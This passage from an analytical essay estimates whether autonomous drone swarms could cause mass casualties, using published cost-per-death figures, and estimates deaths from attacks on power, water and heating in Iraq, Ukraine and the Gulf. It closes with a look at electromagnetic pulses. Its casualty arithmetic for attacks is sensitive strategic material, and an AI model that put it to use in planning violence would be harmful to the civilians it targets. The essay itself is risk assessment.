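This estimate assumes that every drone works perfectly and is delivered to the right place, that nobody defends themselves, and that the attacker has a motive. Turchin described the cost as insurmountable even for a superpower and expected delivery to cost more than the drones. He concluded that the drones of 2018 posed no global risk.

"Insurmountable" seems too strong, since the United States spends about three times as much on its armed forces every year. Turchin later suggests that a superpower might pay up to $100 billion for such a weapon, which would require drones at $10 each. He thinks mass production could reduce the price further. He calculates that the unit cost would fall sevenfold when output rises a thousandfold, which is about 18% for each doubling. A drone that cost just under $10 in bulk would then cost about $1.30.

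That growth in output has not happened. Turchin relied on a forecast that companies would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021 and that sales would double every two years, which would mean roughly 380 million in 2026. But Maas and colleagues put actual sales at about five million in 2020 and cite a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. A $30 toy is also an unrealistic starting point, because it lacks the range and onboard computer the scenario requires. Ukraine makes simple attack quadcopters by the million, and they still cost around $500 each.

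Turchin turned the objections to his model into four conditions for a global catastrophe:

- Artificial general intelligence would have to arrive late compared with narrower AI and cheap manufacturing, leaving several years in which drones could hunt people but superintelligence did not yet exist.
- Drones would have to become extremely cheap. Turchin's abstract gives a limit of $1 each, but the body of the article allows $10.
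- Defences would have to fall behind.
- Military powers would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians.

He adds elsewhere that the drones, perhaps with help from larger carriers, would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres.

As of late 2026, few of these conditions hold. AI has advanced much faster than drones have become cheaper, the reverse of what Turchin's scenario requires. No government is known to have adopted a strategy of killing foreign populations with swarms. The condition on defence is the hardest to judge, because defences work well against large, slow drones but much less well against small ones near the front.

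Turchin put the chance of this chain of events at about 1%, but he gave no calculation or time limit, so the figure means little more than "unlikely but possible". He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. He expected humanity to survive even if swarms alone killed nine people in ten.

### What a million deaths would cost

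Anthony Aguirre, one of the four who had answered Scharre, published a more modest estimate. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, supposed that factories could make a small lethal drone for $100, that half would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost:

cost per death = ($100 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = $400.

At that rate, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. Aguirre compared this with a nuclear strike on San Francisco that might kill 200,000 people, and argued that drones would be about as cost-effective to make and use, and far cheaper to develop. At his figure of $400 per death, the $25 million in the *Slaughterbots* boast would be enough to kill 62,500 people, or half of a city of 125,000.

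The calculation is easy to extend to larger numbers, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The table compares Aguirre's assumptions with harsher ones based on the war in Ukraine: $500 per drone and a success rate of one in four. The success rate is based on Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, who states that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. Both sets of assumptions double the cost to cover delivery.

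| Deaths | Drones, on Aguirre's figures | Cost | Drones, on the harsher figures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | 400,000 | $400 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | 4 million | $4 billion |
| 8.3 billion (everyone) | 16.6 billion | $3.3 trillion | 33.2 billion | $33 trillion |

On Aguirre's assumptions, enough drones to kill a million people would cost $400 million. World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2024, according to SIPRI, so the world's armed forces spend that much roughly every 80 minutes, and cost would not stop a major power. Ukraine says its factories can make four million drones a year, twice the number needed. Enough drones to kill everyone alive would cost about a fifth more than a year's world military spending, an enormous sum but a conceivable one if governments spread it over a decade. Production is a tighter limit.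 Ukraine's factories would need more than 4,000 years to make the 16.6 billion drones required. But the world makes more than a billion smartphones a year, so it could probably build that many small electronic devices if governments devoted whole industries to the task.

Aguirre's success rate is probably much too high. In 2024, Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones, and its military claimed about 430,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded. If drones caused 70% of those casualties, Ukraine made about seven drones for each casualty they caused. If one in four of those casualties died, that is about 29 drones per death, compared with Aguirre's two. The comparison is rough because many of the drones were for reconnaissance or remained in storage, and soldiers who are dug in and protected by jammers are harder to kill than civilians. Still, it suggests that calculating the cost from a drone's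 price and hit rate gives only a lower limit.

### Why the sums fail at larger scales

The estimate for the whole population has a mathematical flaw that hardly matters when the target is one city. It assumes that an attacker whose first drone misses will send the second to the same person, and that a drone never attacks someone who is already dead. Without such perfect information, an attacker who sent two drones after every person, each with an even chance of success, would leave a quarter of humanity alive. In general, if *n* drones go after each of *N* people and each succeeds with probability *s*, then

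expected survivors = *N* × (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

With *s* at one half, it would take 21 drones per person to reduce 8.3 billion people to fewer than 5,000, a population that might still be able to recover. That is about 174 billion drones, which would cost $35 trillion at Aguirre's prices. An attacker could use far fewer by repeatedly searching for survivors, but would then need to know who was still alive across the whole world.

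Even this formula overstates what the attacker could achieve, because it assumes everyone has the same chance of being killed. Some people would be almost impossible to reach. If drones could not reach 1% of humanity, 83 million people would survive no matter how many drones the attacker built.

Some people would be out of reach mainly because drones have limited range. Turchin estimated that a small battery-powered drone flies for about ten minutes and covers one or two kilometres. A circle with a two-kilometre radius covers less than 13 square kilometres, so covering the world's habitable land would take about eight million of them. A reader who replied to Aguirre's post thought a range of one or two kilometres too optimistic for a $100 drone and estimated about 100 metres. Drones such as the Shahed fly much farther, but a Shahed costs about $35,000. Turchin's scenario needs a system that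 is both cheap and long-range, and cheap drones still lack that range.

Delivery therefore becomes more expensive as an attack spreads. Aguirre's extra $100 per drone might be realistic in a dense city, where many people live within a short flight of one another, but it would not cover reaching a family on an isolated farm or a small island. The attacker would also have to transport about 1.7 million tonnes of drones, assuming 16.6 billion of them at 100 grams each.

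Weather would also reduce the success rate. Light drones fly poorly in strong wind, heavy rain and ice, and cold weakens their batteries. An attacker could wait for good weather over one city, but a worldwide attack would meet bad weather somewhere. Turchin notes that drones meant for long-term use would have to withstand the weather, and that their moving parts are more likely to fail than the parts of a smartphone.

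Aguirre's critic also argued that most people are inside buildings or vehicles at any given time, that news of an attack would spread quickly by phone, and that the drones would run out of power within minutes. Turchin had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that people cannot live in their basements for more than a few days and that only a few thousand could use well-supplied bunkers. Who is right depends on how long the danger lasts, since shelter would save most people from a half-hour attack but not from one that kept them indoors for weeks.

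Defenders would also have time to prepare, at least on a global scale. A single city might be taken by surprise, but building billions of drones would take years and occupy industries that other countries can observe. The first attack would also warn everyone else. Turchin argues that defences are expensive and always lag behind new weapons, citing missile defence. Cheap interceptor drones are a partial counterexample, though his argument is stronger for the smallest attacking drones.

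### Do limited production and cheaper weapons still rule it out?

Maas and colleagues considered Turchin's and Aguirre's estimates in 2022 and concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, partly because too few were being made. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that buyers worldwide would acquire about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. They accepted that converting the whole consumer drone industry to weapons production could make such a catastrophe possible, and that a state preparing for war with an equally powerful state might rapidly increase production.

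Russia and Ukraine have since done that. On one night in June 2026, Russia launched a third as many long-range attack drones as Jane's had forecast the world would buy in ten years. The comparison is not quite fair, because the forecast covered purpose-built military aircraft and most of the drones now made are simple quadcopters. Still, a small peacetime market is a poor guide to how many drones factories can produce in a war.

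Limited production is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2022, but it still applies. Four million drones, a year's output at Ukraine's stated capacity, would kill two million people on Aguirre's assumptions. At the rate suggested by the fighting in Ukraine, they would kill about 140,000, far short of a global catastrophe. Almost none of the drones made today choose their own targets, so an attacker would also have to add reliable targeting software to millions of them.

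Maas and colleagues' other argument, that cheaper weapons already exist, has held up better. They cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. If each bomb or warhead killed 100,000 people, the cost per death would be about $50 for the B61, $160 for the Minuteman and $180 to $530 for the North Korean weapon. The B61 and North Korean figures exclude the aircraft or missile. Even so, a country that already has nuclear weapons would save little or no money by using drones at Aguirre's $400 per death.

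A country without nuclear weapons would first have to spend billions of dollars on a nuclear programme and obtain fissile material, which other governments watch closely. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that drones could be attractive because they don't depend on such tightly controlled materials. Their cost argument therefore explains why the nuclear powers have little use for a swarm designed to kill civilians, but it gives other governments much less reason to reject one.

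### Is killing indiscriminately easier?

In July 2026, Choussat argued that autonomous drones could become dangerous to whole populations before they become useful to armies, the reverse of what most discussions assume. A drone on a battlefield must distinguish friendly soldiers from enemies, cope with camouflage and decoys, and damage armoured vehicles, which is why armies still rely on human pilots. A drone intended to kill anyone it finds only has to move around a city and recognise a human being. According to Choussat, drones could already map the inside of buildings and find people there by 2022, although those models typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. He expects a crude, disposable version to cost only thousands within a few years, if it does not already.

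In his scenario, many drones remain a danger in a city for days or weeks, much as landmines do. Many people would die at first, but more would die later because they could not go out for food or medical care and nobody could safely bring it to them. He compares this with life near the front in Ukraine.

The point about targeting is convincing. Kallenborn worries about software that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, but that flaw would hinder only an attacker who cares about the difference. Choussat's weapon, however, costs much more than Aguirre's. If a drone cost $2,000, Aguirre's formula would give $8,000 per death, or $8 billion for a million deaths. A government could afford that, but very few other groups could.

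The comparison with Ukraine is also of limited help, because villages near the front remain dangerous as crews a few kilometres away launch new drones every day. In the city Choussat imagines, the attacker may have no such crews nearby. The number of working drones would fall as they attacked, broke down or lost power, while soldiers and rescuers from elsewhere tried to clear them. Drones with very simple recognition software might also be easier to deceive. Breaking Defense notes that carefully placed reflective tape can fool at least some object-recognition software.

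Choussat describes the remaining technical work as fitting navigation, sensors and a weapon into one small, efficient machine. That may understate the difficulty, since making thousands of cheap machines work reliably without supervision usually takes years of testing. In 2020, three years after the release of *Slaughterbots*, Aguirre's critic observed that nobody was publicly developing the drones it showed, and took this as a sign that they were harder to make or less useful than the film suggested. That argument is weaker now that Russia and Ukraine are testing drones that may choose their own targets. Even so, the few known cases of possible autonomous killing all come from wars in which the attackers had military objectives.

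A broader objection is that anyone willing to kill at random already has simpler ways to do it. A commentary on Portside pointed out that killers in Rwanda murdered 850,000 people in three months in 1994, mainly with machetes and garden tools, and that terrorists have killed dozens of people with ordinary vehicles. It also said that most armed forces could not afford to develop tiny killer drones for mass use. Events have made the point about cost less persuasive, but the point about simpler methods still holds. A government that wanted to kill the population of a city could bomb it, besiege it or cut off its water.

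The organisers of the Rwandan genocide needed a very large number of killers who were willing to attack their neighbours or could be pressured into it. Autonomous drones might allow a few people to kill on that scale without persuading anyone else to kill. They would still need workers, but a factory worker need not know how the drones will be used. The strongest reason to treat autonomous drones as more than another expensive weapon is that they could reduce the number of willing participants needed for mass killing.

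### Who would want such a weapon?

Terrorists are the attackers in much of *Slaughterbots*, but they would find it hard to kill on the scale that Aguirre describes. Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could expand its attacks globally or prepare them unnoticed. According to Kallenborn, the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. That campaign was frightening and effective, but thousands of times smaller than an attack with 200,000 autonomous drones.

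On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had perhaps a billion dollars but lacked the skill to make biological weapons. Its attempt failed so badly that a member fell into a vat of what the group believed was a deadly toxin and came out unharmed.

Russell replied that drones are different because terrorists may not have to make them. No company openly sells biological weapons, but several already advertise weapons with autonomous functions. If factories produced small ones in huge numbers, he expected them to spread like Kalashnikov rifles, about 75 million of which are now in private hands. Kallenborn agreed about simple quadcopters but thought large, sophisticated swarms would remain limited to more capable states. Both points seem right. Terrorists could plausibly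 obtain enough autonomous drones to kill hundreds or thousands of people, especially after a major power had developed the software. Turchin imagines so many terrorists with drones that together they could kill almost everyone, but separate groups with different enemies would have no reason to coordinate attacks on the whole world's population.

Weaker states have a clearer motive to build drone swarms. Choussat thinks swarms would add little to the power of the United States or China but could help a state without nuclear weapons deter a stronger enemy. Chemical weapons are hard to spread over a whole city, and a biological weapon might infect the country that released it, whereas a state could use drones to threaten one city without endangering the rest of the world. Drone parts are also common in consumer goods, which makes it hard for other governments to stop production.

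Kallenborn judged in 2020 that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, because an enemy has many possible defences against them and nuclear weapons are more reliable. In a later article, Kallenborn allowed that swarms might be useful for states without nuclear weapons. The 2020 judgement seems better for now, because a deterrent works only if the enemy believes the attack would succeed, and that is hard for a government to prove without using its drones. Small drones also have to be launched from nearby, so they would threaten a neighbour much more than a superpower on another continent.

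This kind of deterrent could still lead to terrible regional wars if many countries adopted it. But a state that wants to threaten a rival's cities does not need billions of drones, and it would value drones partly because their effects stay in one place.

Governments that want to destroy a particular group may be the most worrying potential users. In a Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn argues that civilian deaths would not deter some states, and cites the firebombing of Dresden, the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons and genocides in Africa. Aguirre fears that the ability to select victims would make mass killing easier to justify, because killers could tell themselves they were attacking only people who deserved it. Drones would also leave buildings and land intact for the attacker to use. These features make genocide more likely but extinction less likely, since the perpetrators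 intend to survive and keep the territory.

Only great powers could plausibly build billions of drones, and they have little reason to build them to kill civilians. Turchin suggests they might build far too many for other reasons. He notes that the Soviet Union accumulated about 100 times as many nuclear weapons as it would have needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States, because it expected to lose most of them to a first strike or to defences. Competing drone arsenals might grow in the same way. Even then, most of the drones would probably be designed to destroy other weapons, and an order to attack people everywhere would endanger the country that gave it. Turchin's route to extinction therefore depends on a mistaken command or on someone else taking control of an arsenal built for war.

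## How many people die when a country's power, water and fuel systems are attacked?

A strike on a power station can endanger hundreds of thousands of people without a weapon having to reach each of them, because cities need electricity for water, heat and medical care. The best-studied case is Iraq in 1991. *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (Daponte, 1993) estimated that about 111,000 Iraqis died that year from the health effects of the Gulf War, roughly 30 times the number of civilians who died in the bombing and fighting. Other estimates are lower, and attacks on similar systems in Ukraine appear to have killed a much smaller share of the population.

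### From a power cut to a death

The water supply often fails soon after the electricity. Pumps stop, and people on upper floors lose pressure first. Treatment works can no longer clean the water properly. Sewage pumps also stop, so waste can overflow into the rivers and wells people use when their taps run dry. Diarrhoea then spreads, and a small child can die of dehydration within days.

In cold countries, the heating fails too. Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) finding that more than 30% of Ukrainian households rely on district heating, in which a central plant pumps hot water to many buildings. If the plant stops, people switch on electric heaters, which further strains a grid already short of power. Most of the deaths come from heart attacks, strokes and lung disease, because cold narrows the blood vessels, raises blood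 pressure and makes blood clot more easily; few people freeze to death indoors. In the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026), Michele Heisler of Physicians for Human Rights says the risk of death peaks five or six days after severe cold and can last for about 23 days.

Other effects take longer. Food, vaccines and insulin spoil without refrigeration. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel and rarely power everything. The UN monitors in Ukraine report in *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter are exposing Ukraine’s civilians* (HRMMU, 2026) that clinics postponed procedures, and that people who could not manage the stairs were stuck at home when the lifts stopped. Businesses that close stop paying wages, so families without savings buy less food. Malnourished people are more likely to die of infections.

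A death certificate in such cases gives heart disease or diarrhoea as the cause, not a missile strike three weeks earlier. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected had the event not happened:

excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected without the war.

Nobody can observe the second number. The first is often missing as well, because war disrupts the offices that register deaths.

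### Iraq in 1991

A US-led coalition bombed Iraq for six weeks in early 1991 to drive its army out of Kuwait. The bombing cut Iraq's electricity output to a few per cent of the pre-war level. United Nations sanctions had restricted Iraq's trade since August 1990. After the ceasefire, the Iraqi government crushed uprisings in the Kurdish north and the Shia south.

Daponte estimated about 205,500 excess deaths in 1991. Some 56,000 were soldiers and 3,500 were civilians who died in the war itself. Another 35,000 people died in the violence that followed. The remaining 111,000 died from the health effects of damaged infrastructure, and she calculated that number by comparing death rates with and without the war:

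excess deaths = Σ *N*ₐ × (*w*ₐ − *b*ₐ),

where *N*ₐ is the number of people in age group *a*, *w*ₐ is their chance of dying within a year at post-war rates, and *b*ₐ is the chance had there been no war. Projecting the 1987 census forward gave her a population of 18.4 million and about 110,000 expected deaths. A survey in August 1991 had found that 93 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, against the 37 she would have expected.

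The survey covered only children. For everyone else, Daponte used model life tables, which infer death rates at all ages from the rate among infants. About 70,000 of the 111,000 deaths were among children under 15, so the other 41,000 come from the tables rather than a count of adults. Daponte acknowledged that the tables may not suit a population that has just been through a war. She also applied the August rates to the whole year, assuming that worse conditions in the spring and better ones in the autumn would cancel out.

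The US Census Bureau estimated 70,000 deaths from health effects. It assumed that infant mortality rose only from 67 per 1,000 before the war to 81. Daponte thought this pre-war rate was much too high because the bureau had overlooked two good surveys from 1989 and 1990, and she was probably right. Her broader conclusion, that health effects killed more people than the fighting, is less secure than she suggested. She pointed out that it would hold even at the highest American estimate of Iraqi military deaths, 100,000. But it would not hold if the Census Bureau's figure of 70,000 were also correct.

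The epidemiologist Alberto Ascherio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992), estimated that about 46,900 more children under five died between January and August 1991 than expected. The estimate came from a nationally representative survey of 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households, in which an international team asked mothers which of their children had died and when. Daponte's figure for children is similar, but her post-war infant death rate came from the same survey, so any error in the survey would affect both estimates.

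The evidence does not support the claim in Green Left's *Iraqi children pay for war* (1992) that all 46,900 deaths were directly related to the war. Zaidi (1994), in *War, Sanctions, and Humanitarian Assistance*, treats war, sanctions and internal violence as joint causes. Sanctions made the effects of the bombing worse by keeping out parts needed for repairs. *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), by the team behind the August survey, warned that Iraq desperately needed food, medicine and spare parts for power stations, water purification and sewage treatment. Daponte later wrote, in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties* (2007), that separating the effects of war from those of sanctions in Iraq "can be impossible".

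Child mortality rose more in the regions that had uprisings. In the survey by Ascherio and colleagues, it rose to about 5.3 times its earlier level in the north and 3.4 times in the south, but only 1.7 times in Baghdad, which had lost its power but had no uprising. Many of the northern deaths were among Kurds who fled into the mountains. *Acute malnutrition and high childhood mortality related to diarrhea* describes how children there died quickly, even though they had been in good health and relief came promptly. Bad water killed them, but most had left home because of the army, not a power cut. Baghdad therefore gives a better estimate of the effect of attacks on infrastructure alone, although it was also richer than the provinces and probably had its services repaired first.

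Iraqi mortality data later drew much heavier criticism. In 1995 Zaidi co-authored a survey that suggested sanctions had killed more than half a million children, but in 1997 she reported that follow-up interviews had produced much lower death rates. In *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* (1999), Richard Garfield found no agreement on the size of the increase, its causes or who was responsible. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government then showed that child mortality had doubled. Surveys after the 2003 invasion found no such rise, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 results.

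Those disputes mainly concern the later years of sanctions, and the foreign team that carried out the 1991 survey worked independently of the government. But there is also reason to doubt the 1991 adult figures. When interviewers asked Iraqis in 2011 about the deaths of their brothers and sisters, the answers implied about 40,000 adult deaths from the Gulf War. Daponte's total, including soldiers and rebels, was about 132,000. The 40,000 figure is probably too low, because people forget deaths after 20 years and the survey missed families that had emigrated or died out. Tens of thousands of Iraqis probably died from the war's health effects, most of them small children, but 111,000 is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

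### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine's generating capacity fell from 38 gigawatts in 2021 to 12 by mid-2024, according to *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*. Russia had destroyed some plants and occupied others, including Europe's largest nuclear power station. Repairs brought capacity back to 17.6 gigawatts before the winter of 2025–26. Russian strikes then damaged or destroyed about nine gigawatts, more than half of the total, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026) by OSW, a Polish state research institute.

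That winter was the hardest of the war until then. In Kyiv, where the temperature fell as low as −25°C, about 6,000 of the city's 11,000 blocks of flats lost heating several times, for days at a stretch. OSW estimates that this affected two million people. After strikes destroyed one of the city's heat and power plants, some 1,100 blocks had no central heating for the rest of the winter. In early February, residents had electricity for one and a half to two hours a day, Lister and Gak (2026) report in *‘We must get through the next few days’*. A man whose flat had cooled to 3°C told them that about half the people in his building had moved out.

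Kyiv's city administration told the Kyiv Independent in March that health authorities had recorded no deaths from loss of heating or electricity, and only a few from cold outdoors, mainly among homeless people. Al Jazeera's *In Ukraine, deaths from hypothermia rise as Russia attacks energy system* (2026) reported at least ten deaths from cold-related illness across the country by 10 February. Both numbers are almost certainly far too low, because when someone dies of a stroke in a freezing flat, the doctor will usually record the stroke and not the cold.

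The national register of deaths gives a better indication. Ukraine recorded 259,853 deaths in the first half of 2026, nearly 11,000 (4%) more than a year earlier, and Kyiv recorded 20,121, about 2,000 (11%) more, according to hromadske's *Deaths in Ukraine nearly four times higher than births* (2026). National deaths had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, most recently by 2%, according to Opendatabot's *Mortality decreased by 2% over the year* (2026). If they had fallen by another 2%, Ukraine would have recorded about 16,000 fewer deaths in the first half of 2026 than it did.

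Direct attacks on civilians explain little of the increase. Russian strikes killed just over 1,300 civilians in those six months, according to ZMINA's *Ukraine’s mortality rate exceeds birth rate fourfold* (2026), but they also killed many people in early 2025. A bad winter for flu across the region doesn't seem to explain it either. Poland registered slightly fewer deaths in the first quarter than a year earlier, as TVP Info's *Ludność Polski liczy 37 mln 281 tys. osób* (2026) reports. Hungary's death rate fell from January to April, according to KSH's *5,410 children are born and 9,946 people lose their lives* (2026).

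Still, the increase can't be read as an estimate of deaths from power cuts, because Ukraine's population is ageing, millions of people have moved, and the register may include soldiers whose deaths officials confirmed only this year. Kyiv's deaths had also risen by 2% in 2025 while the national total fell, perhaps because people had moved there from the front. Nobody appears to have published an excess-death estimate for the winter. *The environmental health impacts of Russia’s war on Ukraine* says that the war's indirect effects have probably harmed more civilians than its weapons, but gives no count. Marvi, Sikder and colleagues, in *Machine learning reveals drivers of cold-related illness during energy infrastructure attacks*, surveyed 2,311 households about illness rather than deaths. The register is consistent with several thousand deaths from cold and lost services, or with far fewer.

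This winter could be worse. Russia carried out 116 attacks on energy sites in one week of November, according to Outlook India. Early that month, 80% to 85% of Kyiv's electricity customers were without power at once, according to Adevărul's *Kievul se confruntă cu cea mai grea iarnă de până acum*. Ukraine was then generating more electricity than it used, but the damaged grid could not carry enough of it to where it was needed.

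### The Gulf in 2026

The war between the United States and Iran had damaged more than 80 energy facilities across the Middle East by mid-April, the head of the IEA said in Anadolu Agency's *Over 80 energy sites hit in Iran war, recovery to take time* (2026). Qatar's main gas export terminal lost 17% of its capacity, and CBS News quotes the country's energy minister as saying repairs could take five years. These losses were very expensive, but they did not leave local people without power because most of the fuel was for export.

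Losing the water supply is a more immediate danger. Kuwait gets about 90% of its drinking water by removing salt from seawater, Oman about 86% and Saudi Arabia about 70% (Hammerschlag, *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant*, 2026). Most of these plants share a site with a power station and stop working without it. A drone damaged a desalination plant in Bahrain in March, but the water authority reported no effect on supplies (Associated Press, *Iranian drone damages desalination plant in Bahrain*, 2026). An attack on a Kuwaiti plant later that month killed a worker (Al Jazeera, *Iranian attack damages Kuwait power and desalination plant, kills worker*, 2026).

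In July, after the ceasefire collapsed, Iran hit Kuwaiti power and water plants four times in four days. Residents of Kuwait, one of the hottest countries in the world, turned off their air conditioning to keep the grid running (AFP, *Kuwaitis cut down AC use in peak summer to save electricity*, 2026). Each Gulf state has several plants and enough stored water to cover a short interruption, but Kaveh Madani of the United Nations University warns that repeated attacks could force rationing within days (Valente, *Attacks on Desalination Plants Threaten the Systems Sustaining Gulf Life*). Iranian officials say that American strikes damaged a desalination system near Jask, in southern Iran, and cut off water to 20 villages, though Washington has not confirmed responsibility.

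Iranian drones also struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates during the war, and another drone landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking and payment services failed. Such an outage could become deadly if people could not buy food or hospitals lost access to their records for long, but companies can often move computing work to another site, which a city cannot do with its water supply.

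### Why the death tolls differ

The table compares the Iraqi estimates with the increase in registered deaths in Ukraine. The percentages assume populations of 18.4 million for Iraq, about 30 million for government-held Ukraine and about three million for Kyiv.

| Case | Additional deaths | Share of population | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991, Daponte | 111,000 | 0.60% | Health effects, modelled from a child survey |
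| Iraq, 1991, US Census Bureau | 70,000 | 0.38% | Health effects, modelled with other death rates |
| Ukraine, first half of 2026 | 10,900 | 0.04% | Increase in registered deaths from all causes |
| Kyiv, first half of 2026 | 2,000 | 0.07% | Increase in registered deaths from all causes |

Even if lost services caused the entire increase in deaths in Kyiv, Iraq's death toll was five to nine times as high relative to population. Iraq's losses were more complete, as its grid collapsed within weeks, whereas most Ukrainians had power for at least part of the day. Ukraine could also make repairs. According to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Ukraine has endured most challenging winter* (2026), the ministry had partly restored 3.5 of the nine gigawatts of damaged capacity by early March and had received 114 shipments of equipment from foreign partners. Iraq was under an embargo and had to take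 parts from one broken plant to repair another.

Imports made a similar difference. Neighbouring countries supplied about 20% of the electricity Ukraine used that winter. Ukraine's only working refinery has probably closed for good, but traders imported almost 50% more fuel in February 2026 than a year earlier, apparently because so many people were using generators. Strikes in October 2025 temporarily cut domestic gas production by 40% to 60%, but output for the year fell by only about 7%, and imports covered the shortfall. Kyiv's hospitals received 120 generators, 18 boiler houses and 18 wells, according to hmh.news (2026), and the city opened heated shelters where people could stay overnight.

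The people at risk also differed. Iraq had a very young population, with about six births per woman, and small children are the first to die when water becomes unsafe. Ukraine has few babies and many pensioners, so cold is the greater danger there. Before their wars, infant mortality was about 39 per 1,000 births in Iraq and seven in Ukraine. But good health beforehand offers only limited protection, as the deaths of Kurdish children showed. Moving away helps if there is somewhere safe to go. Residents of Kyiv could stay with relatives or cross into Poland, while the Kurds went to mountainsides without clean water or latrines.

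### Do drones make these attacks deadlier?

In six weeks in 1991, the US-led coalition used crewed aircraft and cruise missiles to do far more damage to Iraq's power grid than Russia has done to Ukraine's in any winter. A superpower therefore doesn't need drones to do this much damage. Drones mainly let weaker air forces attack distant infrastructure and keep attacking it for years.

Between 1 January and 24 February 2026, Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the facilities of Ukraine's national grid operator alone, according to OSW. At about $35,000 each, 7,000 long-range drones would cost roughly $245 million, about the price of 60 Patriot missiles. But OSW also finds that drones generally cannot destroy larger facilities and that crews can usually repair the damage within several to a dozen hours, so missiles probably did most of the lasting harm.

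How much this matters depends on the speed of repairs. If damage occurs at a steady rate, then

average number of faults at any time = new faults per week × average weeks to repair each one.

In the November week with 116 attacks, Ukraine recorded 161 incidents of damage. At that rate, about 12 faults would exist at any one time if each took half a day to repair, and about 1,400 if each took two months, which is how long residents of one Kyiv building had to expect to wait for heating repairs. The incidents vary too much in size for this calculation to be a forecast, but it explains how a grid can survive thousands of small strikes and still fail if spare parts run out.

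Cheap drones could lead to that result indirectly. Air-raid alerts force repair crews to stop work, and constant switching wears out equipment that hasn't been hit. Defending against drones also takes people and ammunition that are needed against missiles. OSW expects a shortage of Patriot missiles to be Ukraine's most serious problem in the coming winter, partly because the Gulf war used more than a year's production in two weeks. Replacement equipment is also becoming harder to find. Rystad Energy warns in *Gulf war leaves $58 billion repair bill and a global equipment crunch* that repairs in the Gulf will delay energy projects elsewhere, and Ukraine may have to compete for some of the same parts.

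Drones have therefore changed this kind of warfare by making it cheaper to keep a country short of power, but so far they have not produced death rates like Iraq's. Even at Daponte's estimate of 0.6%, a country would lose one million people in a year only if its population were at least about 166 million, which is larger than Russia's. Ukraine has also depended on power, fuel and equipment from neighbours with intact grids, and that help would disappear if those countries were attacked in the same way.

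## Could war destroy the infrastructure that feeds the whole world?

When attacks cut the power in Iraq, Ukraine and the Gulf, other countries still had electricity, fuel and food. Global catastrophic infrastructure loss, a worldwide and lasting failure of electricity and the industry that depends on it, would leave nobody to send help. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that yields of the main staple crops would fall by 35% to 48% once stocks of fuel and fertiliser ran out. Losses of that size could starve hundreds of millions of people, and perhaps billions. But it is hard to see how any attack short of a large nuclear war could cut power on every continent and keep it off for years.

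Moersdorf and colleagues list four possible causes of global infrastructure loss. Coordinated cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions are the wartime causes, while solar storms and extreme pandemics can happen without an attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other suppliers, backup equipment and emergency procedures usually keep a local failure from spreading. A worldwide attack would have to overcome these protections in many countries at once.

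### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground can damage infrastructure without killing anyone directly. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of the thin air, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, producing an intense electromagnetic pulse that lasts a tiny fraction of a second. This pulse can damage electronics, including the small computers that control power grids, pipelines and waterworks. A slower pulse follows as the explosion disturbs the magnetic field. It drives currents through long power lines into the large transformers needed for long-distance transmission, and may overheat them.

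There is little direct evidence of what the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would do to a modern grid. An American nuclear test in 1962 knocked out 36 strings of streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and Soviet tests in Kazakhstan reportedly damaged communications and power supplies. The 1963 test ban ended such experiments. A commission set up by the US Congress later exposed industrial control computers to simulated pulses, and every system failed in some way. Researchers have to rely on computer simulations to study whole grids.

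*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) compares three conflicting simulations of the slow pulse. The first, from 1991, found little damage. In 2010 the engineering firm Metatech calculated that one explosion would collapse the entire American grid. In 2017 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, expected one explosion to damage only a few scattered transformers. According to the review, these results are incompatible, and readers tend to choose between them based on which institution they trust.

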